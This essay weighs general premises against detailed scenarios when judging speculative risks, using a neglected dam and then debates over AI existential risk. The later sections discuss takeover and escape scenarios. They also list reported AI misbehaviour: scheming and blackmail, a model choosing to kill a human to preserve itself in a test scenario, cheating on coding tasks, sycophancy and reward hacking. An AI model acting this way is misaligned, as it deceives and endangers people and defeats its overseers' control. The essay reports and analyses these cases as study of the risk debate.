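# Weighing General Arguments Against Detailed Objections When Judging Speculative Risks

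## What a risk argument is made of, and what an objection can hit

A speculative risk is a possible harm that has no record of past occurrences from which to estimate its frequency. People who warn of such a harm usually make a few general claims about the kind of situation involved and tell a story about how the harm would come about. Critics tend to attack the story, since it has enough detail to check. When they refute it, they often think they have shown that the danger is gone, while the people who gave the warning think they have lost only an example. Such disputes have arisen in physics, chemistry, nanotechnology and, most often in recent years, artificial intelligence. How much a successful objection should change our beliefs about the danger is a question in epistemology, the study of what makes a belief reasonable, and an everyday case can show its parts.

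### A town below an old dam

Suppose a town lies below an earth dam that nobody has maintained for forty years. A resident wants the town to repair it. Her general premise is that unmaintained dams fail. When a neighbour asks how this one would fail, she describes a wet spring in which snowmelt and rain fill the lake until water runs over the top of the dam and erodes it. An engineer then checks the spillway, the channel that lets surplus water past the dam, and finds that it can carry more water than the flood she described would bring.

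Suppose also that the engineer is right. He has settled that a flood of that size will not overtop the wall while the spillway stays clear. He has not dealt with a larger flood, a spillway choked with branches, or a wall whose crest has sunk. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials, in *Understanding Dam Failures*, groups bad spillway design, debris and crest settlement together under overtopping, which accounts for about 34% of dam failures in the United States. Defects in the foundation account for about 30%, and piping, in which seeping water carries soil away until a channel opens through the dam, for another 20%. The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Historical incidents & failures* has the same three shares and puts 10% down to conduits and valves and 6% to other causes. So even a complete answer on overtopping would speak to about a third of past failures. (These are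 shares across all dams. At one particular dam, with a small spillway and a sound foundation, overtopping could be most of the risk.)

Something close to the invented case happened in Michigan on May 19, 2020, when Edenville Dam failed after heavy rain. France, Alvi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams*, found that the lake was still 1 to 1.5 feet below the crest when a section of the embankment gave way. They judged the most plausible cause to be static liquefaction, a sudden loss of strength in loose, waterlogged sand. Engineers of water storage dams had not typically considered it, so it is a good example of an unlisted route, a way for harm to happen that nobody has described in advance. For decades the project's engineers had concentrated on the regulators' demand that the dam pass extreme floods without overtopping. They had analysed the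 stability of only two cross-sections in about 6,000 feet of embankment, neither of them in the stretch that failed. According to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Edenville Dam (Michigan, 2020)*, if the slope had held, the lake would have risen a few more inches and then gone down without overtopping the dam. An engineer who predicted that morning that the flood would not overtop the dam would therefore have been right, even though the dam failed that afternoon.

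France and colleagues also judged that a bigger spillway would almost certainly have prevented the failure by keeping the lake lower. Overtopping and liquefaction are different processes, but at Edenville a high lake contributed to both, so work to prevent one would also have reduced the risk of the other.

### Premises, scenario, mechanism

The resident's case has three layers, and an objection does different work at each.

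A *general premise* is a claim about a whole class of cases from which someone infers a risk, without saying how the harm would happen. One example is "Unmaintained dams fail." If it means that every unmaintained dam fails within a century, a single neglected dam still standing after that time refutes it. If it means that neglected dams fail more often than others, one surviving dam counts for very little and the critic needs figures. Some evidence supports this weaker reading. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials reports that from January 2005 through June 2013, state programmes recorded 173 failures and 587 "incidents", which would likely have ended in failure without intervention. That is more than three incidents for every failure, and a dam that nobody looks after would not get that intervention. These figures still don't give a failure rate for neglected dams, which a critic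 could fairly ask for. If the critic successfully challenges the general premise, any account the resident might give of how the dam could fail loses whatever plausibility it drew from that premise, but evidence about this particular dam, such as muddy water at the foot of the wall, still counts as much as before.

A *scenario* is a particular story of how the harm would come about, step by step, and a *mechanism* is the causal process behind one of the steps. Edenville shows why they need separate names. About three hours after it failed, the water it had released caused Sanford Dam downstream to fail too, and Sanford, unlike Edenville, overtopped. Overtopping is the mechanism, and heavy spring rain and the failure of a dam upstream are two scenarios that involve it. Showing that a spillway can carry the spring flood rules out the rain scenario but not the other. If the engineer had shown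 instead that the wall was made of something water cannot cut, that would have ruled out both scenarios, and any other in which running water has to erode the wall from above.

How much the spillway figures weaken the resident's argument also depends on which of her claims are *load-bearing*, meaning that without them her argument no longer supports its conclusion. If the flood story was her only reason for worry, the figures leave her argument without support. If she would have worried just as much without any story, they weaken it only slightly. She may not have told anyone which is the case, and she may not know herself.

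### Rebutting and undercutting objections

The standard vocabulary for this comes from the philosopher John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*. Reasoning is defeasible when it gives good grounds for a conclusion, but further information could still give us reason to withdraw it. Someone who has seen many swans, all white, has a reason to think that all swans are white. A black swan in Australia defeats that conclusion, even though the earlier swans really were white. Pollock calls the black swan a *rebutting* defeater because it is a reason to think the conclusion false.

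His other example starts with Herbert, an ornithologist, who says that not all swans are white. Then Simon, whom the listener regards as very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This removes the listener's reason for believing Herbert, but it gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent man can be right by accident. Pollock calls this an *undercutting* defeater, which gives a reason to doubt the step from the evidence to the conclusion but leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

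*Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020) argues that these two categories omit some important ways of attacking an argument. Safety engineers regularly use a third. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes a method in which engineers build an argument for a claim about a system and then try to eliminate the doubts about it one at a time. The method distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which target a claim, undercutting defeaters, which target an inference, and *undermining* defeaters, which give reasons to distrust the evidence. If the resident took her flood levels from a broken gauge, pointing this out is an undermining defeater. Undermining and undercutting have much the same effect on the conclusion, which loses the argument's support but may still be true.

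Whether the spillway objection is a rebuttal depends on the claim one has in mind. It is a good rebuttal to "the spring flood will overtop the wall", but it only removes one argument for "this dam is going to fail". If the engineer is thinking of one claim and the resident of the other, each will find the other obtuse.

Pollock also holds that when several arguments bear on one conclusion, it stands if at least one undefeated argument supports it. A defeater can itself be defeated, which can reinstate the argument it had defeated. Edenville illustrates this too. France and colleagues found that every analysis of spillway capacity before the failure assumed that operators could raise the gates clear of the water, but for most of the dam's life they could not. On the day of the failure, the gates were only seven feet open, and the spillway discharged about 27% less than it would have at ten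 feet. Anyone who had relied on those analyses to dismiss a flood warning would have had to reconsider it.

In most disputes about risk, an objection can weaken an argument without defeating it completely. McGrath points out in *Undercutting Defeat* that defeat includes reducing the support a reason gives as well as removing it. The spillway figures can make the resident's conclusion less likely without making it unlikely.

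These objections cannot show that the dam is safe. Logicians use the name *argument from fallacy* for the mistake of concluding that a claim is false because an argument for it fails. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion. The resident would make the same mistake in reverse if she found an error in the engineer's arithmetic and announced that the dam will therefore fail. But if the flood story was the only reason anyone had for expecting a failure, refuting it does justify going back to whatever people would have thought about an old dam before they heard the story, which may be mild concern or none.

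### "Every route is safe" and "some route leads to disaster"

The engineer and the resident also defend claims of different logical form. If he goes beyond his spillway figures and says that the dam is safe, he is making a universal claim, that every route to failure is closed. She is making an existential claim, that at least one route is open. Finding one open route would therefore refute his claim, while showing that one route is closed would only reduce the number of ways she could be right.

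The philosopher of science Karl Popper emphasized this asymmetry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates it with swans and unicorns. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but failing to see a unicorn in one place does not refute "unicorns exist", since there might be one somewhere else. Popper did not count bare existential claims as scientific, because no observation can show them false.

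The resident's claim is slightly easier to refute than the one about the unicorn, because it concerns only one dam. But the engineer still needs something general to refute it. He could list every route to a flood and rule out each one, though people could then dispute whether his list is complete. Or he could find one fact that rules out all of them. If the lake has been dry for years, he doesn't need to answer each story about a flood separately, just as conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines without anyone having to inspect each design.

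Developers of advanced AI systems have begun to take on the engineer's side of this burden in *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) holds that such a case is incomplete until the team has dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. A team that can't close a route may therefore write it down and go ahead, but it can then claim only that the risk is acceptable with the exceptions listed, which is weaker than claiming that every route is safe.

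A critic who finds each disaster scenario improbable cannot conclude from this alone that no disaster will happen. Pollock discusses a puzzle with the same structure. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, there is excellent reason to expect any given ticket to lose, but it would be absurd to conclude that no ticket will win. All one may conclude about each ticket, and likewise about each scenario, is that it is very unlikely. The critic's position is still better than the lottery comparison suggests, because the rules guarantee a winning ticket but nothing guarantees that any of the scenarios can happen.

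### "And" and "or"

An argument is *conjunctive* if every step must hold for its conclusion to follow, so refuting one step is enough to defeat it. It is *disjunctive* if any one of several routes is enough to establish the conclusion, so defeating it requires refuting all of them.

When two steps are joined by "and", the chance of both is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. If there is a 10% chance of a large flood this year, and a 20% chance that the spillway is blocked when a flood of that size arrives, the chance of both is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%. Each further step joined by "and" either lowers the figure or leaves it unchanged.

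When two routes to a loss are joined by "or", the chance of the loss is the sum of their chances minus the chance that both happen. For example, the chance of losing the dam to overtopping is the 2% above if a blocked spillway is the only cause of overtopping and overtopping always destroys the wall. If piping has a 3% chance of destroying the wall and is independent of overtopping, the chance of losing the dam to at least one of them is 0.02 + 0.03 − 0.0006 = 0.0494, just under 5%. If they are not independent, the chance is still between 3% and 5%, and adding more routes cannot lower it.

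*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that both types of model simplify and that real disasters mix them. Its formula describes a disaster that happens if C1 and C2 both hold, or if C3 does. The dam fits this formula, with the flood as C1, the blocked spillway as C2 and piping as C3. Proving that the spillway cannot block reduces the overtopping branch to zero and leaves piping at 3%. How much refuting a branch lowers the total estimate depends on how much of the risk was assigned to that branch. People can also disagree about whether a risk is conjunctive or disjunctive. The page's two examples are models of the same broad subject, catastrophe from advanced AI. Joseph Carlsmith modelled it in 2021 as six conditions that must all hold, and Nate Soares modelled it in 2022 as a set of conditions any one of which would be enough.

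### Two opposite errors

Dismissing a sound general case because one illustration of it is faulty is an example of the argument from fallacy. The town council makes this mistake if it hears that the spillway is adequate, drops the dam from its agenda, and never pays anyone to drill into the embankment.

The opposite error is to protect a weak general case by calling every refuted detail an illustration. When her flood argument is refuted, the resident moves on to the foundation and then to the pipes, without ever becoming less sure. Claiming that the danger has many routes makes this easier. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that someone who gives each of many routes a moderate-sounding probability will arrive at a very large total, and that people rarely add these up openly. They just say that the case is disjunctive, so nobody examines the overestimate.

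An argument can be revised in good faith after a refutation, and Popper distinguished honest revisions by whether they predicted anything new. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. From this they worked out where to point a telescope, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Popper contrasted this with Marxism, whose adherents, he thought, met failed predictions about the collapse of capitalism with excuses that predicted nothing new.

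The same test applies to the dam. If the resident drops her argument about the flood and says instead that the embankment is weak, she has made a claim that engineers can check by drilling. At Edenville, the few borings that engineers made had shown loose sand all along. If borings in her own town's dam bring up dense clay and she answers that something else will go wrong, nobody can prove her wrong, but she no longer gives the council anything to look for.

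## The view that general premises carry the case and scenarios only illustrate it

Many people who warn about advanced AI think their case rests on a few general premises and that any story of how the harm would happen is only an example. The best-known statement of this view is "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write at length about the danger. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do about as wide a range of tasks as a person can.) Most entries on his list are general claims, such as that people will have only one chance to get a dangerously capable AI right, because a failure would kill them. But one entry describes how an AI with internet access could get unwitting people to help it build a microscopic manufacturing system and then use that system to kill everyone at the same moment.

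Yudkowsky calls this story his "lower-bound model". He claims that a sufficiently capable AI could do at least what the story describes, and would do something else only if it expected that to work better. Similarly, watching a stranger lift 80 kilograms shows that he can lift at least that much, but not how much more. Proving the story impossible would be what Pollock calls an undercutting objection, because it would remove the evidence for this minimum without setting a maximum on what the AI could do.

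The stranger differs from the AI in that somebody saw him lift the weight. Yudkowsky's minimum rests on theoretical analyses of nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules), which he says are "sufficient to carry the point". So even for him the story is more than an illustration. If those analyses turned out to be wrong, a reader who believed in the danger because of them would need another reason.

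Yudkowsky also recalls that critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could work out how proteins fold. He has heard this less often since AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that accurately predicts the shapes of many proteins. The step these critics doubted turned out to be feasible, but the other steps in the story remained as uncertain as before.

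Others who hold this view would drop the scenario altogether. In *On AGI Ruin*, a point-by-point response, the blogger thezvi tells readers who dislike the nanotechnology example to ignore it because it isn't important. He thinks that a sufficiently intelligent system that can talk to people or use the internet "simply wins, period", and that the only question is how intelligent "sufficiently" is. Objections to nanotechnology then don't affect the argument, but the general premise needs other support, which its defenders usually draw from chess.

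### Predicting the result without the moves

In a 2008 essay reprinted on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays better chess than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. If he had to guess either man's next move, he could only name the one that looked best to him, which would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't change his predictions about moves, but it does lead him to predict that Kasparov will win, and the game can prove that prediction wrong.

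*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* explains why we can't predict a much stronger opponent's moves. Anyone who could predict exactly where Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, would move could play chess that well themselves. If this is right, we should expect to be unable to say how we would lose to such an opponent, and our inability is no reason to think we would win.

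In many other cases, too, the end is easier to predict than the path. According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of an ice cube in hot water, which will melt even though nobody can trace its molecules. A long run of coin tosses will come up heads about half the time, although nobody can call each toss, and a commenter on a rerun discussion of the 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* asks where such simple statistics stop and intelligence begins. Unlike Stockfish, ice and coins don't respond to what anyone does. If an opponent closes off an attack, Stockfish looks for another one. The argument depends on this responsiveness because people would be trying to stop a dangerous AI. But we can predict what ice will do because we have watched a lot of it melt, and we have no such observations of a superintelligence.

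### How *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the argument

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) answers the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* with a comparison to the chess engine Stockfish. Yudkowsky and Soares could not predict Stockfish's moves, but they could easily predict the winner. They argue that the smarter an AI acting in the world is, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

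The book also tells a story about a company called Galvanic and its AI, Sable. Its publisher, Penguin (2025), describes this as "one possible extinction scenario". In *Part II* of the supplement, the authors say they picked the setup because it is "plausible and easy to write". In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they made the middle of the story slow and easy to follow. They consider it entirely plausible that Galvanic would simply tell Sable to improve itself as much as it could, but they thought readers would find such a fast-moving story less plausible. They also wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have.

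The ending is different, since they call it their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible. Showing that it breaks the laws of physics would therefore refute something they believe, whereas finding Sable's slow expansion unconvincing faults a choice they made partly for readability.

When Soares set out the case on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he listed the basic questions people start with: whether and how AIs can get smarter, why they would want strange things, why that would lead them to kill us, and how they would do it. The Sable story is mostly about the last question. The chess comparison also bears mainly on that question, and it helps only if the others have already been answered.

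### What the chess forecast takes for granted

We can easily predict that Stockfish will beat an amateur because we know how much stronger it is and that it is trying to win, and because the stronger player nearly always wins in chess. Critics doubt all three points in the case of AI.

Chess players' Elo ratings are based on their past results. If one player is rated *d* points below another, his expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player rated 1,100 who faces a program rated 3,500 is 2,400 points behind, so his expected score is 1/(1 + 10^6), or about one in a million. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal gives about that figure for his own chance of beating Stockfish and suspects the real chance is lower.

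There is no such record for a superintelligence, and strength is hard to judge without one. In March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo was playing a match against a leading Go professional, Yudkowsky wrote about its apparent habit of playing games that looked even to human observers and then winning them. AlphaGo lost the fourth game. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, added a note saying that the way it lost had at least partially invalidated his post. (AlphaGo still won the match 4–1, so a forecast of the overall result would have held up better than his account of how it played.)

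thezvi's version avoids having to measure the gap, but at a price. If "sufficiently intelligent" means "intelligent enough to win", then it is true that a sufficiently intelligent system would win, but this tells us nothing about any system that somebody might build. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* offers a better way round the difficulty. It argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could still be dangerous if they came to outnumber people, held more resources and acted together. That replaces a gap in intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure, with a gap in numbers and resources, which people could at least count.

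The chess comparison also doesn't show what an AI would want, because the rules of chess already set the two players against each other. The book's supplement predicts that an AI will reach "whatever destination" it steers toward, but this doesn't establish whether people could live with that destination. A commenter on *Nontrivial pillars of IABIED*, a post about the premises behind the book, lists seven claims that the argument for extinction needs and finds the ones about the AI's motives weakest. He has less trouble with the claims that superhuman AI is possible and that it would have the means to do great harm. Lawfare's review also considers the book's thesis unproven. It says the risk depends on how hard it is to give AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system.

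A large enough advantage in material can outweigh even an enormous difference in chess skill. After working out his one-in-a-million chance, titotal played Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. He lost every game when it was missing only a knight, but won about 2% when it was missing a rook, about half when it was missing two bishops, and about 90% when it was missing its queen. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reaches a similar conclusion by calculation. If a pawn is worth about 200 Elo points, then losing its queen should lower the rating of AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, from about 3,500 to about 1,500, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it easily.

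Other results suggest that people can overestimate how much an advantage in material will help them. titotal found that a grandmaster had once scored 80% against the engine Komodo when it played without a knight. But The Spectator's *Man and machine* reports that LeelaKnightOdds, a program tuned to play without a knight, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura 14–2 in online blitz games. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 340 points for the program, even with the handicap. The players, programs and time limits differed, so the two results don't measure progress cleanly. But they show that a handicap large enough to let a strong player beat one engine may not let a stronger player beat another. To apply this to AI, we would have to know how large a disadvantage it would start with, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

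Chess also has no hidden information and no luck, and a commenter on a second copy of *When do "brains beat brawn" in chess?* doubts that the real world is similar enough. Somebody much cleverer than a meteorologist would still be little better at forecasting the weather a year ahead. The commenter concludes that under a lot of uncertainty, greater intelligence helps on average over a very long time but might not decide a single contest, even one for control of the world. This is a good objection to the certainty of the chess forecast, but a weaker one to the claim that the stronger side would probably win, and most people would still worry if the chance were much smaller.

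### Blocking one route

A second argument for this view is that blocking one route to disaster can make another more likely. Repairing the dam's spillway does not make water more likely to find a weakness in the foundation, but a burglar who finds the front door locked may try the windows. If an AI is trying to get something, each obstacle gives it a reason to look for a way around, so people who have blocked one plan can't subtract that plan's whole share of the risk.

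*Nontrivial pillars of IABIED* calls this idea "Reality is Full of Side-channels". A side channel is an unintended way into a system, as when a thief learns what a machine is computing by measuring how much power it uses. The post argues that a defence against one specific threat, such as tiny machines, would not save anyone, because a superintelligence would win in a slightly different way, perhaps by taking over the defence itself.

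This is a good reason not to treat a list of blocked plans as proof of safety. But locks do prevent some burglaries, because the windows may be barred too and some burglars give up. The argument works only if the adversary can find and use another route. If every route requires the same thing, such as control of some scarce equipment, then denying the AI that thing blocks them all. The argument also assumes a capable and determined adversary, so it can't be used to show that there will be one.

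### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

Critics often take the lack of a detailed, convincing route to extinction as a sign that there isn't one. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, gives three reasons why we might not see such a route even if the danger were real. He calls them persuasion paradoxes. He believes there is a risk, though he thinks the current arguments on both sides are not very good.

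A detailed account of how a catastrophe could happen may itself be dangerous. Working instructions for making a cheap antimatter bomb would be much better evidence of danger than the remark that a superintelligence might discover some, but publishing them would create the danger they were meant to prove. Responsible people will therefore keep their arguments vague, and critics will dismiss the arguments for being vague. Nielsen sympathises with an AI investor who complained about this, but he thinks the vagueness is "something to celebrate and preserve". His point explains why details might be missing from public debate, but it doesn't show that anyone has them, and someone who did could show them privately to a reviewer both sides trusted.

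Another is that a convincing warning may prevent the harm. Nielsen imagines someone publishing a convincing argument, around 1940, that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire. Governments would then have been much less likely to build and use them. He also thinks that fears about the climate have helped renewable energy grow by about 15% a year, while fossil fuels have grown by a few percent at most. If a warning works, the disaster never happens, and the warning can be hard to tell apart from a false alarm afterwards.

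The last is that, by definition, any pathway that humans can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so someone trying to show what a superintelligence could do can offer only plans that a human could think of. Nielsen adds that we can still anticipate some limits, such as that a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics or prove that 2 + 2 = 5. His claim about pathways is a little too strong, since people can often describe what they can't carry out. An amateur chess player can plan to trade queens and win the endgame, and still be unable to do it against a grandmaster. A scenario can therefore name the stages of a plan and leave the hard parts to the AI, but critics will then ask about those parts.

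Nielsen says that these obstructions hold whether the worry is well founded or "total baloney", and that they make it hard to argue for or against the risk. "You have no detailed scenario" would be a reasonable objection to many dangers, such as meteor strikes or natural pandemics. It isn't especially compelling here, because there are good reasons not to write one down. But the lack of a scenario isn't evidence for the danger either. Nielsen thinks people fall back on "vibe and tribe" because there is so little evidence to settle the matter.

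### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen offers a general premise that doesn't depend on a chess match or an AI with hostile aims. He asks the reader to imagine asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a simple recipe that would let one person destroy the world at low cost. He calls this a *recipe for ruin*. Whether one exists depends on physics and current technology, and he finds that intuitions about it differ widely, even among scientists.

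One of Nielsen's examples comes from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which a form of ice that is solid at room temperature freezes the oceans by turning any water it touches into more of itself. A common rebuttal is that, if such ice were possible, it would have formed by chance long ago. Nielsen accepts that this makes it unlikely to form by accident in the next thousand years, but he points out that chance would almost never produce even a moderately complicated arrangement of molecules. Someone might still design the ice, and the general rebuttal hardly addresses that possibility, though it covers every way the ice could form by accident.

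For a superintelligence to bring about disaster in this way, a recipe would have to exist, the AI would have to find it, the AI's safeguards would have to fail to keep the recipe from people, and somebody would have to be willing and able to use it. Nielsen doubts that we can rely on any of these steps failing, but he also says that finding a recipe might be hard even for a superintelligence. Someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power still could not deduce that human bodies use DNA. They would have to look, because it depends on how evolution happened to go. He expects a superintelligence to get furthest by thought alone where accurate theories already exist, and to need experiments elsewhere. Experiments take time and equipment, and people may notice them, which limits the claim that a superintelligence "simply wins, period".

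### A reply that is always available

Anyone can respond to any refutation by saying that the refuted details were not essential to the argument, so the argument risks being unfalsifiable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge in the title of their paper, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

Calling scenarios illustrative is a good reply to a critic who has only found a fault in one of them, but not to a critic who disputes the general argument. Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, criticises several scenarios, including one in which an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical that the brain uses in reward. A commenter replies that the scenarios are "merely illustrative". Engineers could probably guard against any one failure, the commenter says, but there will be many, and nobody can think of them all in advance. Loosemore's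 main argument is that an AI intelligent enough to be unstoppable would know that its own reasoning could be mistaken, and so would not press on with a plan that its makers were telling it was an error. If he is right, he has ruled out every scenario of this kind. The commenter grants that this is a claim about AI in general, but calling the scenarios illustrative does not answer it, whether or not it is correct.

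People can also say that their argument never depended on a particular premise. For years, Yudkowsky's institute talked about AI that rapidly improves itself until it is far beyond human control. When the critic Collier treated this as "a key plank" of the case, *Contra Collier on IABIED* replied that the book shows it is "not load bearing", because its story deliberately uses an AI that can't improve itself much. Removing a premise can make an argument stronger, as long as what remains supports the conclusion. But if rapid self-improvement had been one of someone's reasons for expecting disaster, giving it up should make them at least slightly less confident.

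Yudkowsky is also less forgiving when other people can't fill in the details. He thinks survival will require a *pivotal act*, something that stops anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. Nobody has named one that a weak, safe AI could perform, and he says this is because none exists. thezvi, who agrees with most of the list, doesn't think the lack of proposals is strong evidence for that, partly because he wouldn't publish such an idea if he had one. Nielsen makes the same allowance for people who can't give a detailed route to disaster. Yudkowsky could answer that the cases differ because people need to know a safe plan to carry it out, whereas an AI could carry out a plan that no person had thought of. That explains why lacking a plan is bad, but it doesn't show that none exists.

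### Saying in advance what would end the argument

People who hold this view can best defend it by saying beforehand which premises, if false, would defeat the argument. They can then call a scenario an illustration without seeming to dodge criticism, because critics know which premises to challenge instead.

Yudkowsky's list partly does this. He says that ordinary science could solve the problem if people had a hundred years and could retry as often as they liked, and that practically all of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. Showing that people would survive a failed attempt and learn from it would therefore refute most of his argument, whatever one thinks of nanotechnology.

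thezvi restates the list as nine premises and a conclusion, "DOOM", and says how far he accepts each one. He is least convinced that, within two years of the first group being able to build an AGI, five more groups will be able to do it too. If they can't, people might have longer to work on safety. He still thinks that the chance of disaster is unacceptably high even if all his doubts are right. This is a weaker conclusion than near-certain doom, so his doubts did make a difference, though he doesn't put a number on it.

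*Nontrivial pillars of IABIED* comes closest to what a critic could want. Its author accepts the case but says that, if he is wrong, one of three "pillars" has probably failed. One concerns side channels, another is the claim that general intelligence beats specialised systems even at their own tasks, and the third is the claim that engineers will soon outdo natural selection at nearly everything. He says the second might fail because specialised systems could do better by exploiting peculiarities of a particular problem, and the third because evolution is still far ahead at making sturdy physical things that grow instead of wearing out.

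Engineers can compare specialised and general systems, and they can try to build machines that grow. Side channels are harder to test. If a fairly weak AI gets out of a well-designed container, that supports the claim, but if it fails, a believer can say that a stronger one would have succeeded. However, his confidence before the test must equal the average of his possible confidence levels after it, weighted by how likely he thinks each result is. So if a failed escape would not change his confidence at all, a successful one shouldn't either. Suppose he is 60% confident, thinks an escape as likely as not, and would rise to 70% if he saw one. Then he must fall to 50% if the AI stays in, since 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6.

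## The view that a risk claim must rest on a demonstrated mechanism

The resident who worries about the old dam can support her general premise with records, because engineers have counted how many dams fail and why. No such records exist for an unprecedented danger, so many critics hold that a general premise about one counts for little until somebody supports it with either a mechanism detailed enough for others to check or a prediction that has been tested.

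The best argument for this view is that general premises are easy to come up with. For example, more intelligent species tend to displace less intelligent ones, but people have also made cars, planes and electricity safer by using them and fixing whatever went wrong. Both generalisations are fair, but they suggest opposite conclusions about AI, and we can't tell from either whether AI is more like the species or the technologies. A detailed mechanism is harder to defend, because it commits its author to particular steps, and a chemist or an engineer may find one that fails. If the steps survive checking, we have learned something we couldn't have learned from the generalisation.

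### Predictions about the AIs that already exist

Barnett and colleagues founded the company Mechanize and say that their critics accuse them of working to destroy the world. Their essay criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. They ask the pair for a theory that is supported by evidence and makes testable predictions about weaker systems, and agree that it would be unreasonable to ask them to produce an unfriendly superintelligence.

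A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The book's thesis is falsifiable in principle, since somebody could build a superintelligence and everyone could survive. But if the thesis is true, building one would leave nobody alive to learn the result. If the thesis also makes no predictions about earlier systems, nobody can test it beforehand. Barnett and colleagues call such a theory "functionally unfalsifiable".

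The closest thing to empirical support that they found is a list of six cases in the book's online supplement. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as signs that AIs have "alien drives", which only mostly coincide with being helpful:

- Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, schemed and resorted to blackmail.
- Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
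- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- The chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are distinctly human. They think the list fits a theory of "human drives" better, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a real person. They add that the behaviours are rare. They also note that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, and argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, so would superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

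People have done nearly everything, so it is hard to name a bad act that would count as alien. Yudkowsky and Soares do name some, such as the strange things AIs do when users give them prompts designed to break their training. Barnett and colleagues set these aside because they see no reason to think that future AIs will face inputs chosen to trip them up. That may be right, but a theory of human drives should also say in advance what would refute it, which is the standard they set for its rival. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay points out that preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous, since one superintelligent human with selfish aims would be a serious risk. Another commenter replies that this may be a good argument, but it isn't the one in the book.

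Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI's friendly behaviour is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues say that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, yet we rightly ignore the possibility that he plans to poison everyone unless we have specific evidence of a plot. We can ignore it because we have known many coworkers and hardly any were poisoners. We have no such experience of superintelligences, so if training would make good and bad AIs equally pleasant, we can't infer an AI's goals from its pleasantness. But this doesn't make bad goals likely, and Barnett and colleagues are right that a mere possibility is no reason to believe in a plot.

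They also say that the theory would most naturally lead us to expect present AIs to plot against everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. This is hard to reconcile with the charge that the theory is unfalsifiable. The absence of such plots counts against the theory only if the theory predicts them, in which case it can be tested. Part of their complaint is about how the theory's defenders behave. They say Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee that AIs with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly, yet have always maintained that their theories were compatible with whatever happened.

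A forecaster deserves credit for a successful prediction only if it could easily have been wrong. A commenter on the essay makes this point against people who praise Yudkowsky for foreseeing how modern AIs misbehave. In 1998 researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle by rewarding it for heading towards a goal. They forgot to penalise it for heading away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius, collecting reward on each lap. The commenter argues that specialists already knew that programs exploit badly designed rewards, so repeating the point later took no special insight.

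Some defenders of risk claims reject the demand for experiments altogether. One commenter says that many arguments about AI are logical, and that they give reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems. The commenter complains that when researchers produce the behaviour in a weaker system, critics call the set-up artificial, although it was meant only to show that the behaviour is plausible. This complaint is fair when no evidence would satisfy the critics. But someone who expects trouble only from very capable systems can still say roughly how capable they would have to be, and what milder trouble should come first.

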